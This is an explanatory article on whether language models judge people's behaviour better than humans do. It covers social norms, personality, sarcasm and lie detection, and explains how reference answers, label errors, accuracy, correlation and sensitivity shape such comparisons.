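# Can language models judge human behaviour better than people do?

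## What does it mean to judge people better than people do?

Large language models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are computer programs that learn from huge amounts of text and write replies to requests. Since at least 2023, researchers have given these models descriptions, transcripts and recordings of people and asked them to judge, for example, whether a speaker is lying, whether someone was rude or what a person is like. The researchers then compare the models' answers with those that people give. The judge in such a comparison is the person or model that receives an account or recording of someone's conduct and gives a verdict or rating.

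The results can look contradictory. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) found that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 came closer to the average American rating of everyday behaviour, such as laughing at a job interview, than any of the 555 participants' own ratings did. Popular Science's *AI still can’t beat humans at reading social cues* gives the opposite impression. That article covers *Modeling Dynamic Social Vision Highlights Gaps Between Deep Learning and Humans* (Garcia, McMahon and colleagues, 2025), which tested more than 350 models on three-second video clips and found that the image and video models predicted people's social ratings of the clips poorly.

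Both findings can be true, since the two tasks have very little in common. The norms study used short written phrases and asked for a group's average opinion. In the video study, Garcia and colleagues took the numbers that each model computed internally from a clip and fitted them to viewers' ratings of, for example, how far the people in it were communicating, without asking the models any questions. The language models worked from captions that people had written. Some of the models were several years old, and Popular Science noted that the latest from OpenAI and Anthropic were missing. Newer models can take in a video and answer questions about it directly. In *SocialReasonBench* (2026), which tests this ability, Google's Gemini 3 Pro was among the best, and models were generally better at recognising what someone intended than at working out causes or what would have happened otherwise.

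### Four kinds of verdict

Suppose a colleague, Maria, leaves a meeting twenty minutes before it ends. The people still in the room could make several quite different judgements about her.

They could judge what Maria did or what she meant by it. She may have had a train to catch, or the last speaker may have annoyed her. There is a fact about her motive, even if only she knows it, so a judge who picks the wrong motive is mistaken. Deciding whether someone is lying is the same kind of judgment.

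They could also judge what others would think of it. Suppose ten colleagues each rate Maria's exit from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate), and the average is 4.2. A judge who guessed 4 did well. Estimating how a group would judge something, rather than giving one's own view, is called perspective-taking. It also has a right answer, but that answer is a fact about the ten colleagues, so it would still be 4.2 if Maria had been on her way to a hospital and nobody knew.

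A train ticket might settle why she left, but no document settles whether she was wrong to leave. Ten colleagues can agree with each other and still be unfair to her. Researchers therefore tend to use the opinions of some group of people as the standard, which means they are measuring how well a judge matches those opinions, even if the paper's title suggests otherwise.

Her manager may also have to rate how well she performed in that meeting or over the year. Ratings like that combine facts anyone can check (she finished the budget on time) with a standard somebody chose (budgets matter more than sitting through meetings).

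A model could predict the room's irritation to within half a point and still be wrong about the train.

### What goes into a comparison

Any claim that a model beat people depends on the material, question, reference answer, human baseline and score that the researchers chose.

The material is whatever the judge gets to see, which for Maria might be one line of text, a transcript or a video of the whole meeting. The question is the exact wording. "Was it appropriate to leave?" and "How appropriate would most people here find it?" are different questions, and in the norms study the people answered the first while the models answered the second. (Strimling and colleagues argue that someone who rates appropriateness is already reporting a shared standard, so that the two come to much the same.)

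A study scores judges against a reference answer. Sometimes this is a ground truth, which the researchers know independently of anyone's judgement, for instance because they told the speaker to lie. Often it is the average of the verdicts the study collects from people, called raters.

The human baseline is the score that people get on the same task. Researchers can easily end up without a proper one. For example, *Evaluating point-light biological motion in multimodal large language models* (2025) used clips in which moving dots stand in for human bodies. Its human score of 93.5% came from two people who judged clips of a single actor, so it is weak evidence of how people would do on the study's other clips, which showed social interactions.

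Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, reviewed decades of studies comparing professionals' predictions with those of formulas, and set rules to keep the comparisons fair. They excluded studies in which the two sides judged different people, because one side might have had easier cases. For the same reason, they excluded comparisons in which the professionals could decline to answer and the formula could not. They did include studies in which the professionals had extra information, because that advantage could not explain a result in which the professionals did worse.

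### Reading the scores

Accuracy is the share of cases that a judge gets right. To interpret it, we need to know the chance level, which is the score expected from guessing. This is 50% with two equally common answers and 33.3% with three. On the social clips in the moving-dots study, where chance was 33.3%, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 49.95%, about a quarter of the way from guessing to a perfect score. Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 28.57%, roughly the chance level. Accuracy can also mislead when one answer is much more common than the others. If nine statements in ten are true, a judge who believes everybody scores 90% without detecting a single lie.

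Predictions of ratings on a scale need other measures. Suppose Ana and Ben each try to predict the ratings, from 0 to 9, that Maria's team would give to three ways of behaving in a meeting.

| Behaviour | Team's average | Ana's prediction | Ben's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves early without a word | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Leaves early with an apology | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| Stays to the end | 8 | 9 | 7 |

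The mean absolute error is the average size of the misses, whether they are too high or too low. Ana misses by 1 every time, so her error is 1. Ben misses by 0, 1 and 1, so his is 0.67, which makes him closer. Correlation measures how well two sets of numbers rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. A constant shift doesn't affect it, so Ana, who is always exactly one point too generous, has a perfect correlation of 1 with the team. Ben's is about 0.92, because he gives apologising and staying the same rating.

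So Ana does better on one measure and Ben on the other, from the same three predictions. The same thing happened with real models in the norms study. GPT-5 had a slightly higher squared correlation with the American averages than GPT-4.5 (0.91 against 0.89), but a larger mean absolute error (0.81 of a point against 0.68). The correlation matters more to someone who only wants to rank behaviours from worst to best, while the error matters more to someone who plans to act whenever a rating drops below 4.

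### People against formulas

Simple statistical methods were predicting behaviour better than people long before language models existed. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 men on parole in Illinois. He took 21 facts about each man, such as his age, his offence and his earlier convictions, and counted how many were favourable. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) reports that of 68 men with at least 16 favourable facts, one committed another crime, while of 25 men with fewer than five, 19 did. According to Grove and Meehl, prison psychiatrists were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided.

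The psychologist Paul Meehl collected about 20 studies of this kind in a 1954 book, *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. One of them pitted college counsellors against an equation with two inputs, an aptitude score and school grades, in predicting the marks of first-year students. The counsellors had both numbers, plus further test scores, an eight-page form and an interview with each student. They tied with the equation on the women and lost to it on the men. In fact the formula did at least as well as the professionals in every study. (Meehl had originally credited one to the clinicians, but its statistics turned out to be inflated.)

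Later reviews reached the same conclusion. Of the 136 studies that Grove and Meehl counted, the formula did better in 64, the professional did better in 8, and the two were about level in 64. They counted a gap of roughly 60% correct against 50% as doing better. The full analysis, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), found that formulas were about 10% ahead on average and that professionals did relatively worse when they had interview material. Recht summarises a separate 2006 review of 48 predictions, in which statistics did better on 52% and clinicians on 10%. The results in medicine are less one-sided. Colunga-Lozano, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) found that doctors often matched or beat prediction models at telling which patients were at higher risk, although the models' stated probabilities were closer to the actual outcomes.

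Recht thinks a count of 21 facts beats a psychiatrist almost by definition. If ten parolees have identical files and seven of them will keep their parole, a rule that predicts success for all ten gets seven right. A psychiatrist who has only the same file, and picks out three as bad risks on a hunch, will get 5.8 right on average (70% of the seven he expects to succeed and 30% of the three he expects to fail). In Recht's notation, if a share *q* of the people with a given file succeed, and *S(p, y)* is the score for predicting *p* when the outcome is *y*, then the average score for that file is *q·S(p, 1) + (1 − q)·S(p, 0)*. This expression includes nothing about the individual beyond the file. Once researchers have agreed to score by averages, the best prediction therefore depends only on how often people with the same file succeed, and a formula can count that better than a person can.

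A clinician can still do better by noticing something that is not in the file. Meehl's example was a professor who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays but has just broken a leg. Meehl accepted that such cases exist, but said one should count how often the clinician is right when making such exceptions, which means judging the clinician by averages too.

Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell (2015) extended the comparison to personality in *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans*. They used data from 86,220 volunteers who had filled in a 100-item personality questionnaire and shared their Facebook Likes. A program learned which Likes went with which traits, and its predictions correlated at 0.56 with the volunteers' own scores. Ratings by friends, who described the volunteers on a 10-item form, correlated at 0.49. Squaring those figures gives the share of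 the differences between people that each judge accounted for, about 31% for the program and 24% for the friends, so the program was more accurate but still left most of the differences unexplained. According to *Facebook's Infection*, a University of Cambridge press release on the study, the program needed 10 Likes to beat a work colleague, 70 to beat a friend, 150 for a family member and 300 for a spouse.

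In that study, accuracy meant agreement with people's descriptions of themselves. "More accurate than your friends" therefore means closer to your own description, and a friend who rightly disagreed with that description would have scored lower for it.

### A judge that nobody built for the task

Burgess's count and the Facebook program were each built for one job. A general language model can be given such a job without any training on it, which researchers call "zero-shot" use. *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users* (2023) was an early test of this, in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 estimated personality from Facebook status updates.

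Recht's argument favours a rule based on counted outcomes for people like those in the test. Nobody has done that counting for a chatbot, so any skill it has must come from what it learned from text in general, and only a test can show whether it has any. The result also depends on the wording of the request, since the same model can give its own verdict or predict a group's. And a model may be withdrawn before anyone can test it again. Strimling and colleagues tested GPT-4.5 in May 2025, and OpenAI retired it that summer, whereas anyone can still add up Burgess's 21 facts.

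The evidence on personality is split. *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text* (Wright, Ringwald and colleagues, 2026) had seven commercial models score people from recorded streams of thought and daily video diaries. Agreement between the models' scores and people's self-ratings was about as high as, or higher than, established benchmarks, including the usual agreement between a person and someone who knows them. But *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (2025) tested GPT-4.1 Mini, a Llama model and a DeepSeek model on 555 interviews and found that their ability to infer personality was limited. In *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, agreement with self-reports rose as researchers tailored the model to the task, and zero-shot models did worst. The three studies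 used different models and different kinds of talk, so it is hard to say which difference explains the mixed results.

The publicity for the Wright study is an example of a missing human baseline. The University of Michigan's *Say what's on your mind, and AI can tell* opens by suggesting that AI may understand you better than your close family and friends do, but states further down that the study did not test the models against the judgements of friends or family. The models were compared with figures from earlier research on other people.

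### Where models already judge people

Companies are already using language models to judge people's behaviour, though the research is not settled. The clearest case is content moderation, which means judging whether somebody's post broke the rules. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has been testing moderation tools that run on large language models. By June, the company said that AI was doing half of its content review (Hutchinson, *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, 2026).

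A second use is fraud detection, which involves judging what someone is up to. Meta (2026) announced in March that its newer systems were stopping 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught, and were identifying accounts that impersonated celebrities. Meta also reported that, on adult sexual solicitation, the systems caught twice as much violating content as its review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes. It did not say who determined which decisions were mistakes.

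Meta later gave a more modest figure. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, quotes a November statement that the company's systems make 13 percent fewer mistakes than humans on average. Employees told the Guardian that the systems miss nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and take down posts that should have stayed up. Both accounts could be accurate, because the average over all posts can improve while decisions in languages with fewer posts get worse.

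## What can count as the right answer?

Suppose Maria slips out of her meeting early, and her colleague Tom says, "Nice of you to drop in." To test whether a model can tell if Tom meant to insult her, researchers need a reference answer. There are six common sources for one.

| Source | What the researchers have | Did Tom mean to insult Maria? |
|---|---|---|
| Experimenter | They staged the meeting and told Tom to tease Maria in a friendly way | No |
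| Record | Maria complained, and Tom signed an apology for insulting her | Yes |
| Tom's own report | He writes in a private survey that it was a joke | No |
| Expert answer key | A specialist in workplace conflict classes the sentence as a sarcastic attack | Yes |
| Pooled opinion | Seven of ten colleagues hear friendly teasing | No |
| Later outcome | Two weeks later, Tom shouts at Maria in front of a client | Yes |

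Apart from the staging, all of this could happen to the same Tom within a month. He could make a joke, apologise for it to keep the peace, and later lose his temper over something else. Whether a model is right to answer "no" depends on which row the researchers picked.

### Where reference answers come from

An experimenter's instructions can supply the right answer to questions about what someone did or meant, because the researchers know it before anyone judges the case. They still have to trust the person to follow the instructions. The instructions don't establish what the person felt, since Tom may be annoyed with Maria whatever he was instructed to do.

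*A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) examined how 289 reports on lie-detecting software established who was lying. Only 12.46% used statements that researchers could fully check, such as descriptions of an object or a video. Another 38.06% mostly told people to lie or be truthful and assumed they complied, although liars often borrow from true memories and truthful people can include false details. Software scored about 5.7 percentage points higher on this second kind of material, possibly because instructions separate lies from truths more cleanly. Similarly, insults written on request may be easier to spot than spontaneous ones.

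Records, such as confessions and court verdicts, suit questions about what someone did, especially when nobody could run an experiment. *Semantics of Subterfuge* (2026) tested GPT-4o and other language models on real trial testimony, with the outcome of each trial deciding whether the testimony counted as truthful or deceptive. If a court convicts an innocent person who told the truth, a judge who believed that person loses a point. The Wilson Center for Science and Justice at Duke University lists 455 cases in the United States in which DNA evidence overturned a conviction. More than 100 involved a false confession, and nearly all of those confessions included details that, according to prosecutors, only the culprit could have known. Michigan State University (2025) reports that false confessions played a part in 15% of the exonerations of 2024. (Both figures cover only mistakes that somebody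 discovered, so they don't tell us how often records are wrong in general.)

The actor's own report can serve as the right answer for motives and feelings, which nobody else can observe directly. People can lie about them, forget them or flatter themselves, and Tom has an obvious reason to say he was joking. But comparing outsiders' judgments with these reports shows how much outsiders miss. For *iSarcasm*, Oprea and Magdy (2019) collected tweets from people who said whether they had meant them sarcastically, and showed 459 of the tweets to three raters each. The majority of the raters agreed with the writer on 383 tweets (83%), but they missed 26 of the 87 sarcastic ones, and 50 of the 111 tweets they judged sarcastic were sincere.

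Emotions seem to be harder still. For *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 123 people to label the emotions in their own social media posts, then scored other judges against those labels. The score, F1, combines the share of the writer's emotions that a judge found with the share of the judge's answers that were correct (1 is perfect). Raters of the same age group, gender and race as the writer got 0.32, and raters with less in common got 0.28. Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did better, with 0.40 overall, but that is still a low score.

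An expert answer key suits standards that a profession has defined, such as whether a counsellor followed a particular method, but a different expert may write a different key. *Automating Motivational Interviewing Coding in Adolescent Substance Use Prevention* compared an AI coder with two people who checked counselling sessions against such a method. It measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is complete. The AI coder reached 0.66 with one person and 0.264 with the other, while the two people reached 0.52 with each other. Researchers who used only one person's answers as the key would have found the AI fairly good or rather poor, depending on the person. Many written tests of social judgement rely on expert keys.

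Pooled opinion suits questions about what other people think. If seven of Tom's ten colleagues heard his remark as friendly teasing, that answers the question of how they took it, but it is only evidence of what Tom meant. The colleagues could all be wrong about that for the same reason, such as not knowing that Tom and Maria have just had an argument. A majority label also leaves out the three who disagreed. That matters because models depart from human labels mostly on texts that people also disagree about, as *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found with 13 models.

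Researchers can check a prediction against what happened later. In *Conversations Gone Awry* (2018), volunteers read the openings of pairs of online conversations and predicted which of the two would lead to a personal attack. The majority answer of three volunteers was right for 72% of 100 pairs, compared with 50% expected from guessing at random. But an outcome can have causes that don't appear in the material (someone may have shouted because they had lost a contract), and researchers often know the outcomes for only some people, such as the applicants a company hired.

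An outcome can also be somebody's opinion. *Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?* (Tran, Gangavarapu and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on discussions from a Reddit forum. A discussion counted as ending in an attack if a moderator removed a comment for being rude or hostile. The most accurate model, Google's Gemma 2 9B, was right 71.0% of the time, but strictly speaking this figure measures how well it predicted what moderators would remove.

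As with Maria's early exit, none of these sources can settle whether Tom was wrong to say it.

### What faulty labels do to a score

A label is the reference answer for a particular case. Suppose the labels for a yes/no question are right with probability *q*, and a judge is right with probability *p*. Suppose their mistakes are also independent, so the judge is equally likely to be wrong whether the label is right or wrong.

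The judge can match the label in two ways. Both can be right, which happens with probability *pq*. Or both can be wrong, with probability *(1 − p)(1 − q)*, and they still match because a yes/no question has only one wrong answer. Adding the two gives:

*measured accuracy = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)*

If the judge is right 95% of the time and the labels are right 85% of the time, the judge's measured accuracy is 0.8075 + 0.0075 = 0.815. A judge that makes one mistake in twenty therefore appears to make almost one in five. Even a perfect judge would score only 0.85, because every wrong label would count against it.

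Labels this bad are realistic. The raters in the sarcasm study matched the writers 83% of the time, and *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) estimated that between 6% and 21% of the labels in the datasets it examined were wrong. It also found that correcting the labels could raise language models' scores by up to 15%.

Faulty labels shrink the measured gaps between judges but don't change their order, as long as the mistakes in the labels are independent of the judges' mistakes. If 85% of the labels are correct, a true lead of ten points is measured as seven. The order can change when one judge makes the same mistakes as the raters who produced the labels.

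| Judge | True accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the raters, mistakes included | 85% | 100% |
| Never wrong | 100% | 85% |
| Wrong on 5% of cases, independently of the raters | 95% | 81.5% |

The copycat is the worst of the three and gets the best score.

Medical researchers have the same problem when they compare two diagnostic tests using a third that is itself unreliable. *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* simulated such comparisons. When it measured the gap between the two tests as a simple difference, the result was strongly biased only if one test's errors closely followed those of the third test and the other's did not.

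Language models learn from what people write, so they could easily share people's mistakes about each other. *GPT-4 Emulates Average-Human Emotional Cognition from a Third-Person Perspective* (2024) had GPT-4 label the emotions in people's accounts of their own experiences. Its labels were closer to those of average readers than to those of the writers themselves. Where readers tend to misread a writer, a model like this will probably make the same mistake, and scoring it against readers' labels will count that mistake as correct.

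If we don't know whether the mistakes are independent, a score against human labels leaves a wide range of possibilities. Say that a model agrees with the labels on 90 cases out of 100, and that 15 of the labels are wrong. If all ten disagreements fall on wrong labels, the model is right on 95 cases. If all ten fall on correct labels, the model is wrong on those ten and on the 15 faulty ones as well, so it is right on only 75. The people who made the labels were right on 85. The same 90% could therefore come from a model that judges clearly better than they do or clearly worse. (Lam and Stork, in *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels*, derive upper and lower bounds of this sort.)

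High agreement with human labels can show that a model imitates the raters well. It can also show that the model predicts a pooled label better than a single rater does, as Strimling and colleagues found for social norms. But agreement alone cannot show that the model judges better than the people who made the labels, because the model gains points only by agreeing with them.

### Ways round the problem

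The most direct remedy is to get better labels for a random sample of the cases, for instance by asking the writers what they meant or by finding a recording. Researchers can then estimate *q* and check whether the model tends to be wrong on the same cases as the original labels. If the mistakes look independent, they can solve the formula for *p*: *p = (measured accuracy − (1 − q)) / (2q − 1)*. With the earlier figures, that is (0.815 − 0.15) / 0.7, which gives back 0.95.

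Research on spam filters shows why establishing the right answer is worth the effort. *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth* (Cormack and Kołcz) reports that labels from users or third-party adjudicators contain more errors than the best filters make. Treating those labels as the truth would count some of the filters' correct decisions as mistakes.

A second remedy is blind adjudication, in which a new person compares the model's answer with the human one without knowing which is which. Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Quality*, did this with messages that teachers had sent to an AI platform. Three trained people and five models decided what each teacher was trying to do, choosing from 72 categories such as grading or planning a unit. They could pick several categories for one message, so the researchers measured the overlap between two coders as the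 number of categories both chose divided by the number either chose.

An education researcher with school teaching experience, who had taken no part in the coding, compared 855 pairs of answers without knowing where they came from. In the 515 comparisons between a person and a model that produced a winner, the researcher chose the person's answer 265 times and the model's 250 times. Yet the models' overlap with the people averaged 0.30, while the people's overlap with one another was 0.52, which would usually be taken to mean that the models were worse.

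| Model | Overlap with the human coders | Share of decided comparisons won against them |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.34 | 57.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.33 | 49.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.32 | 58.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.28 | 37.3% |
| GPT-4o | 0.23 | 39.8% |

A ranking based on all the decided comparisons put Claude Opus 4.8 first, in a statistical tie with the best human coder, and put GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash above the other two people. For some categories, the people had agreed on a reading that the expert thought too narrow. When only one side had marked a message as about English language skills, for example, the expert backed the models 61% of the time and the people 30%. But for "tiered scaffolding", which means adapting a task to pupils at different levels, the expert backed the people 86% of the time and the models 27%.

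This is good evidence that the choice of reference can change how models and people rank. It is weaker evidence that the models were better, because the result depends on one expert's opinion, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that another expert might have agreed with the human coders.

Blind adjudicators can also agree on a wrong answer. In *Rethinking Emotion Annotations in the Era of Large Language Models*, Niu, El-Tawil and colleagues (2024) showed readers 990 texts on which GPT-4's emotion labels differed from the existing human ones. Without knowing which labels were whose, the readers gave 62% of their votes to GPT-4's. They preferred its labels even in a collection where people had described their own experiences of a given emotion, so the human label came from the writer. Readers can judge how a text comes across, but most of them may well be wrong about what the writer felt.

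It also matters which cases the adjudicators see. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025), a classifier disagreed with the labels on 597 of 1,922 posts, and two specialists found problems with 335 of those cases. The specialists reviewed only the disagreements. Such a review can raise the classifier's score but never lower it, because a post still counts as a success when the classifier and the label are both wrong. Medical statisticians call this discrepancy analysis, and *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* notes that they typically advise against it because its estimates are biased. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), which compares automated graders of AI-written answers, has a better design. Its adjudicator did not see the labels and also reviewed a control sample of cases on which both graders agreed with the label.

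The third remedy is to find a fact that doesn't depend on anyone's reading of the material. *ChatGPT-4 Outperforms Experts and Crowd Workers in Annotating Political Twitter Messages* (2023) asked GPT-4 and human raters to guess from a politician's tweet whether its writer was a Democrat or a Republican. GPT-4 was more accurate than every individual rater and than the crowd workers' combined answers. Because the writer's party was on record, a judge could score higher than the raters by being right where they were wrong. The known answers also showed that both GPT-4 and the human raters guessed "Democrat" too often. This remedy is harder to apply to questions such as a colleague's motive, because the answer is much harder to look up.

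### Construct validity

Even with perfect labels, a test may measure something other than the ability in its title. Construct validity is how well a score supports claims about what the test is meant to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 tests of language models, covering abilities such as reasoning and coding. About 78% of the articles describing the tests defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity, and fewer than 10% of the tests used complete real-world tasks.

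"Sarcasm detection" has meant both spotting the sort of tweet that people tag as sarcastic and working out what a writer meant, which are different skills. Before language models took over this work, researchers trained programs on tweets that carried tags such as #sarcasm or that raters had labelled. One of these programs, MIARN, reached an F1 score of 0.874 on a collection of tagged tweets. When Oprea and Magdy tested it on tweets whose writers had said whether they were being sarcastic, it scored 0.364, while human raters scored 0.616. Their collection was also much smaller, which may explain part of the drop.

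Researchers could check a test of insults by keeping Tom's words and changing the situation. In one version, he and Maria are old friends who greet each other like this every week. In another, he has just lost a promotion to her. If a model calls the remark an insult in both, it is probably reacting to a familiar sarcastic phrase, and a high score on a test full of such phrases would be weak evidence that the model can tell what people mean.

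## Can models tell when people are lying?

If Maria tells her manager that she left a meeting early to catch a train, she could be wrong, for example because she misread the timetable, but she is lying only if she knows there was no train. In their 2026 review of lie-detecting software, Loconte and colleagues define lying similarly, as deliberately trying to make someone believe what the liar knows to be false.

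Detecting lies is the clearest test of how well a model judges people, because researchers can often establish who is lying, for instance by telling people when to lie. For the Miami University Deception Detection Database, 80 speakers each chose one person they liked and one they disliked, then described each person twice on video, once honestly and once pretending to feel the opposite.

Researchers can also let people decide for themselves whether to lie. In one set of interviews, students denied having cheated in a trivia game, and some of the denials were false. Players can also choose to lie in games where they hide a secret role. *Can MLLMs Read the Room?* (2025) used such a game because it provides a ground truth for every statement the players make.

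### How well people do

People are poor at spotting lies. The usual estimate is that they are right about 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. *Hidden in Plain Sight*, by Miah, Anika and colleagues, takes this figure from a 2006 review by Bond and DePaulo. Police officers and other professionals do not do significantly better.

People also believe others too often, which researchers call truth bias. The communication researcher Timothy Levine explains this as a sensible habit in his truth-default theory. Most people are honest most of the time and a few prolific liars tell many of the lies, so we believe what we hear unless something makes us suspicious. People are so reluctant to call anyone a liar that they often overrule software that does so with confidence, as Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) found in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*.

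Some methods raise human accuracy to around 70%. Interviewers can make lying take more mental effort, for example by asking for the story in reverse order. According to Loconte and colleagues' 2026 review, accuracy in earlier research was 71% for interviews of this kind and 56% for standard ones. Interviewers can also hold back what they know and let a liar contradict it. Simple rules help too, such as judging a statement only by how detailed it is.

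According to truth-default theory, the best ways to catch a lie are evidence and confessions. Markowitz and Levine (2026) note in *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* that tests on recorded statements rule out both. Comparing a model with the 54% score therefore means comparing it with people who could only read, watch or listen, whereas Maria's manager could also look up the train.

### Sensitivity and response bias

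A year earlier, *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments* (Markowitz and Levine, 2025) reported 12 experiments with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model from 2024. The researchers gave the model video and audio-only recordings of people and asked whether each speaker was lying.

*Can AI tell when someone's lying?* (Higley, 2025), a university press article, reports over 19,000 AI participants. These were all the same model given different invented identities, such as an FBI agent or an undergraduate, so they are not comparable to 19,000 independent people. The identities made no meaningful difference to the results.

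The model was most accurate on statements about people's feelings towards their friends, where it was right 57.7% of the time and judged 71.7% of the statements truthful. When people were questioned about cheating, it instead judged more than three-quarters of them to be lying. In one experiment, it recognised 85.8% of the lies but only 19.5% of the truths.

A judge that calls everyone a liar catches every lie, so the 85.8% means little without the other figure. To get the accuracy, we also need the base rate, which is the share of statements that are lies. If this is *b*, then:

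*accuracy = b × (share of lies caught) + (1 − b) × (share of truths accepted)*

A judge that correctly identifies 85.8% of lies and 19.5% of truths has an accuracy of about 53% when half the statements are lies (0.5 × 85.8% + 0.5 × 19.5%). The same judge's accuracy falls to about 26% when only one statement in ten is a lie (0.1 × 85.8% + 0.9 × 19.5%).

When this judge labels someone as lying, the label is very weak evidence that they are. Suppose it assesses 1,000 people, of whom 100 are lying. It would label 86 of the liars and about 725 of the 900 honest people as lying. Of those roughly 811 people, 10.6% would be liars, compared with 10% of the whole group.

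We can separate a judge's ability from its leaning by assuming that it rates how dishonest each statement sounds and answers "lie" whenever the rating is above some cut-off. Lies sound a bit more dishonest than truths on average, but both vary a lot. If we plot the ratings for lies and truths separately, we get two overlapping bell curves.

Sensitivity is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations (a measure of how spread out a curve is). Response bias depends on where the judge puts the cut-off. A suspicious judge sets it low, which catches more liars but also accuses more honest people. This doesn't move the curves, so sensitivity stays the same.

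Statisticians call this distance *d′* and calculate it as follows:

*d′ = z(share of lies called lies) − z(share of truths called lies)*

Here *z* converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so that *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. Gemini labelled 85.8% of the lies and 80.5% of the truths as lies. Its sensitivity was therefore *z*(0.858) − *z*(0.805) = 1.07 − 0.86 = 0.21, where 0 means a judge cannot tell lies from truths at all.

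A judge with this sensitivity and no bias towards answering "lie" or "truth" would be right about 54% of the time, which is the usual human accuracy. So in that experiment Gemini could tell lies from truths about as well as people usually can, but it judged far too many people to be lying.

The model's leaning probably doesn't explain its worst result. On interviews that people judge correctly more than 70% of the time, the model's accuracy was 15.9% when the share of liars was realistic. Most people are honest under that condition, so the figure mainly reflects how many honest people the model accused of lying.

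But the study's preprint, *The (In)Efficacy of AI Personas in Deception Detection Experiments*, reports that the model performed below chance on these interviews and that its accuracy fell to 15.9% with the realistic mix. If the first score came from equal numbers of liars and honest people, below chance means under 50%, so the model accused honest people more often than liars.

Lies tend to be uncommon in realistic settings, even where people have a reason to lie. *Can MLLMs Read the Room?* includes a table of players' statements in which only 18.9% of 53 declarations about a player's identity were false. A judge that is quick to suspect lies would therefore score better on a test in which half the statements are lies than in most real settings.

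### Newer models and different instructions

Not all models tend to judge that people are lying. In *Reasoning Isn't Enough*, Barkett, Long and Thakur (2025) asked eight models whether each of 200 hotel reviews was genuine. Half were genuine, and the other half were invented by people paid to write them. Each model judged every review with three versions of the question, for a total of 4,800 judgements. Some of the models were "reasoning models", which work through a problem step by step before they answer.

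The neutral version asked whether the writer was lying or telling the truth. Another version first warned that the text might be deceptive. The table combines some of the results with those from the Gemini experiment. The last two columns are calculated from the shares of lies caught and truths accepted.

| Model and question | Lies caught | Truths accepted | Accuracy, half lies | Accuracy, one lie in ten | Sensitivity |
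|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, one experiment | 85.8% | 19.5% | 53% | 26% | 0.21 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, neutral | 33% | 92% | 62.5% | 86% | 0.97 |
| OpenAI o3, neutral | 59% | 75% | 67% | 73% | 0.90 |
| OpenAI o3, with warning | 75% | 74% | 74.5% | 74% | 1.32 |

With the neutral question, o3 was more accurate than Claude 3.5 Haiku when half the reviews were fake, but Haiku would be much more accurate if only one in ten were fake. The two models were almost equally good at telling fake reviews from genuine ones, but Haiku accepted nearly every review as genuine, so it would make fewer mistakes when most of them are.

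The warning seems to have helped o3, although a rise from 67% to 74.5% on 200 reviews could be partly luck. Even at its best, o3 would make a poor accuser. If 100 people in 1,000 were lying, it would accuse 75 of them along with 234 honest people, so about three accusations in four would be false. (Gemini judged recordings and the other two judged reviews, so its row doesn't show that it was the weakest model.)

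On average, the reasoning models judged 59.33% of the reviews truthful, compared with 71.00% for the ordinary models. OpenAI's and Anthropic's reasoning models were less trusting than the ordinary models Barkett and colleagues paired them with, but DeepSeek's was much more trusting (78.67% against 55.33%), so reasoning alone doesn't reliably correct truth bias.

Markowitz and Levine (2026) tested whether models detect lies better with information from research on lying. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash judged 700 statements, which included hotel reviews, opinions of friends, court testimony and two sets of interviews about cheating.

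Four models each judged 700 statements using seven theories of deception, one at a time. They applied each theory to every statement twice, once with only a summary of the theory's principles and once with the summary and six passages from the theory's literature. This produced 39,200 judgements.

Accuracy was almost the same with the extra passages (54.5%) as without them (54.6%). It varied slightly more with the choice of theory, from 50.9% to 58.8%. The theory had a much larger effect on how often the models judged statements truthful, which was 32.2% of the time under one theory and 88.1% under another.

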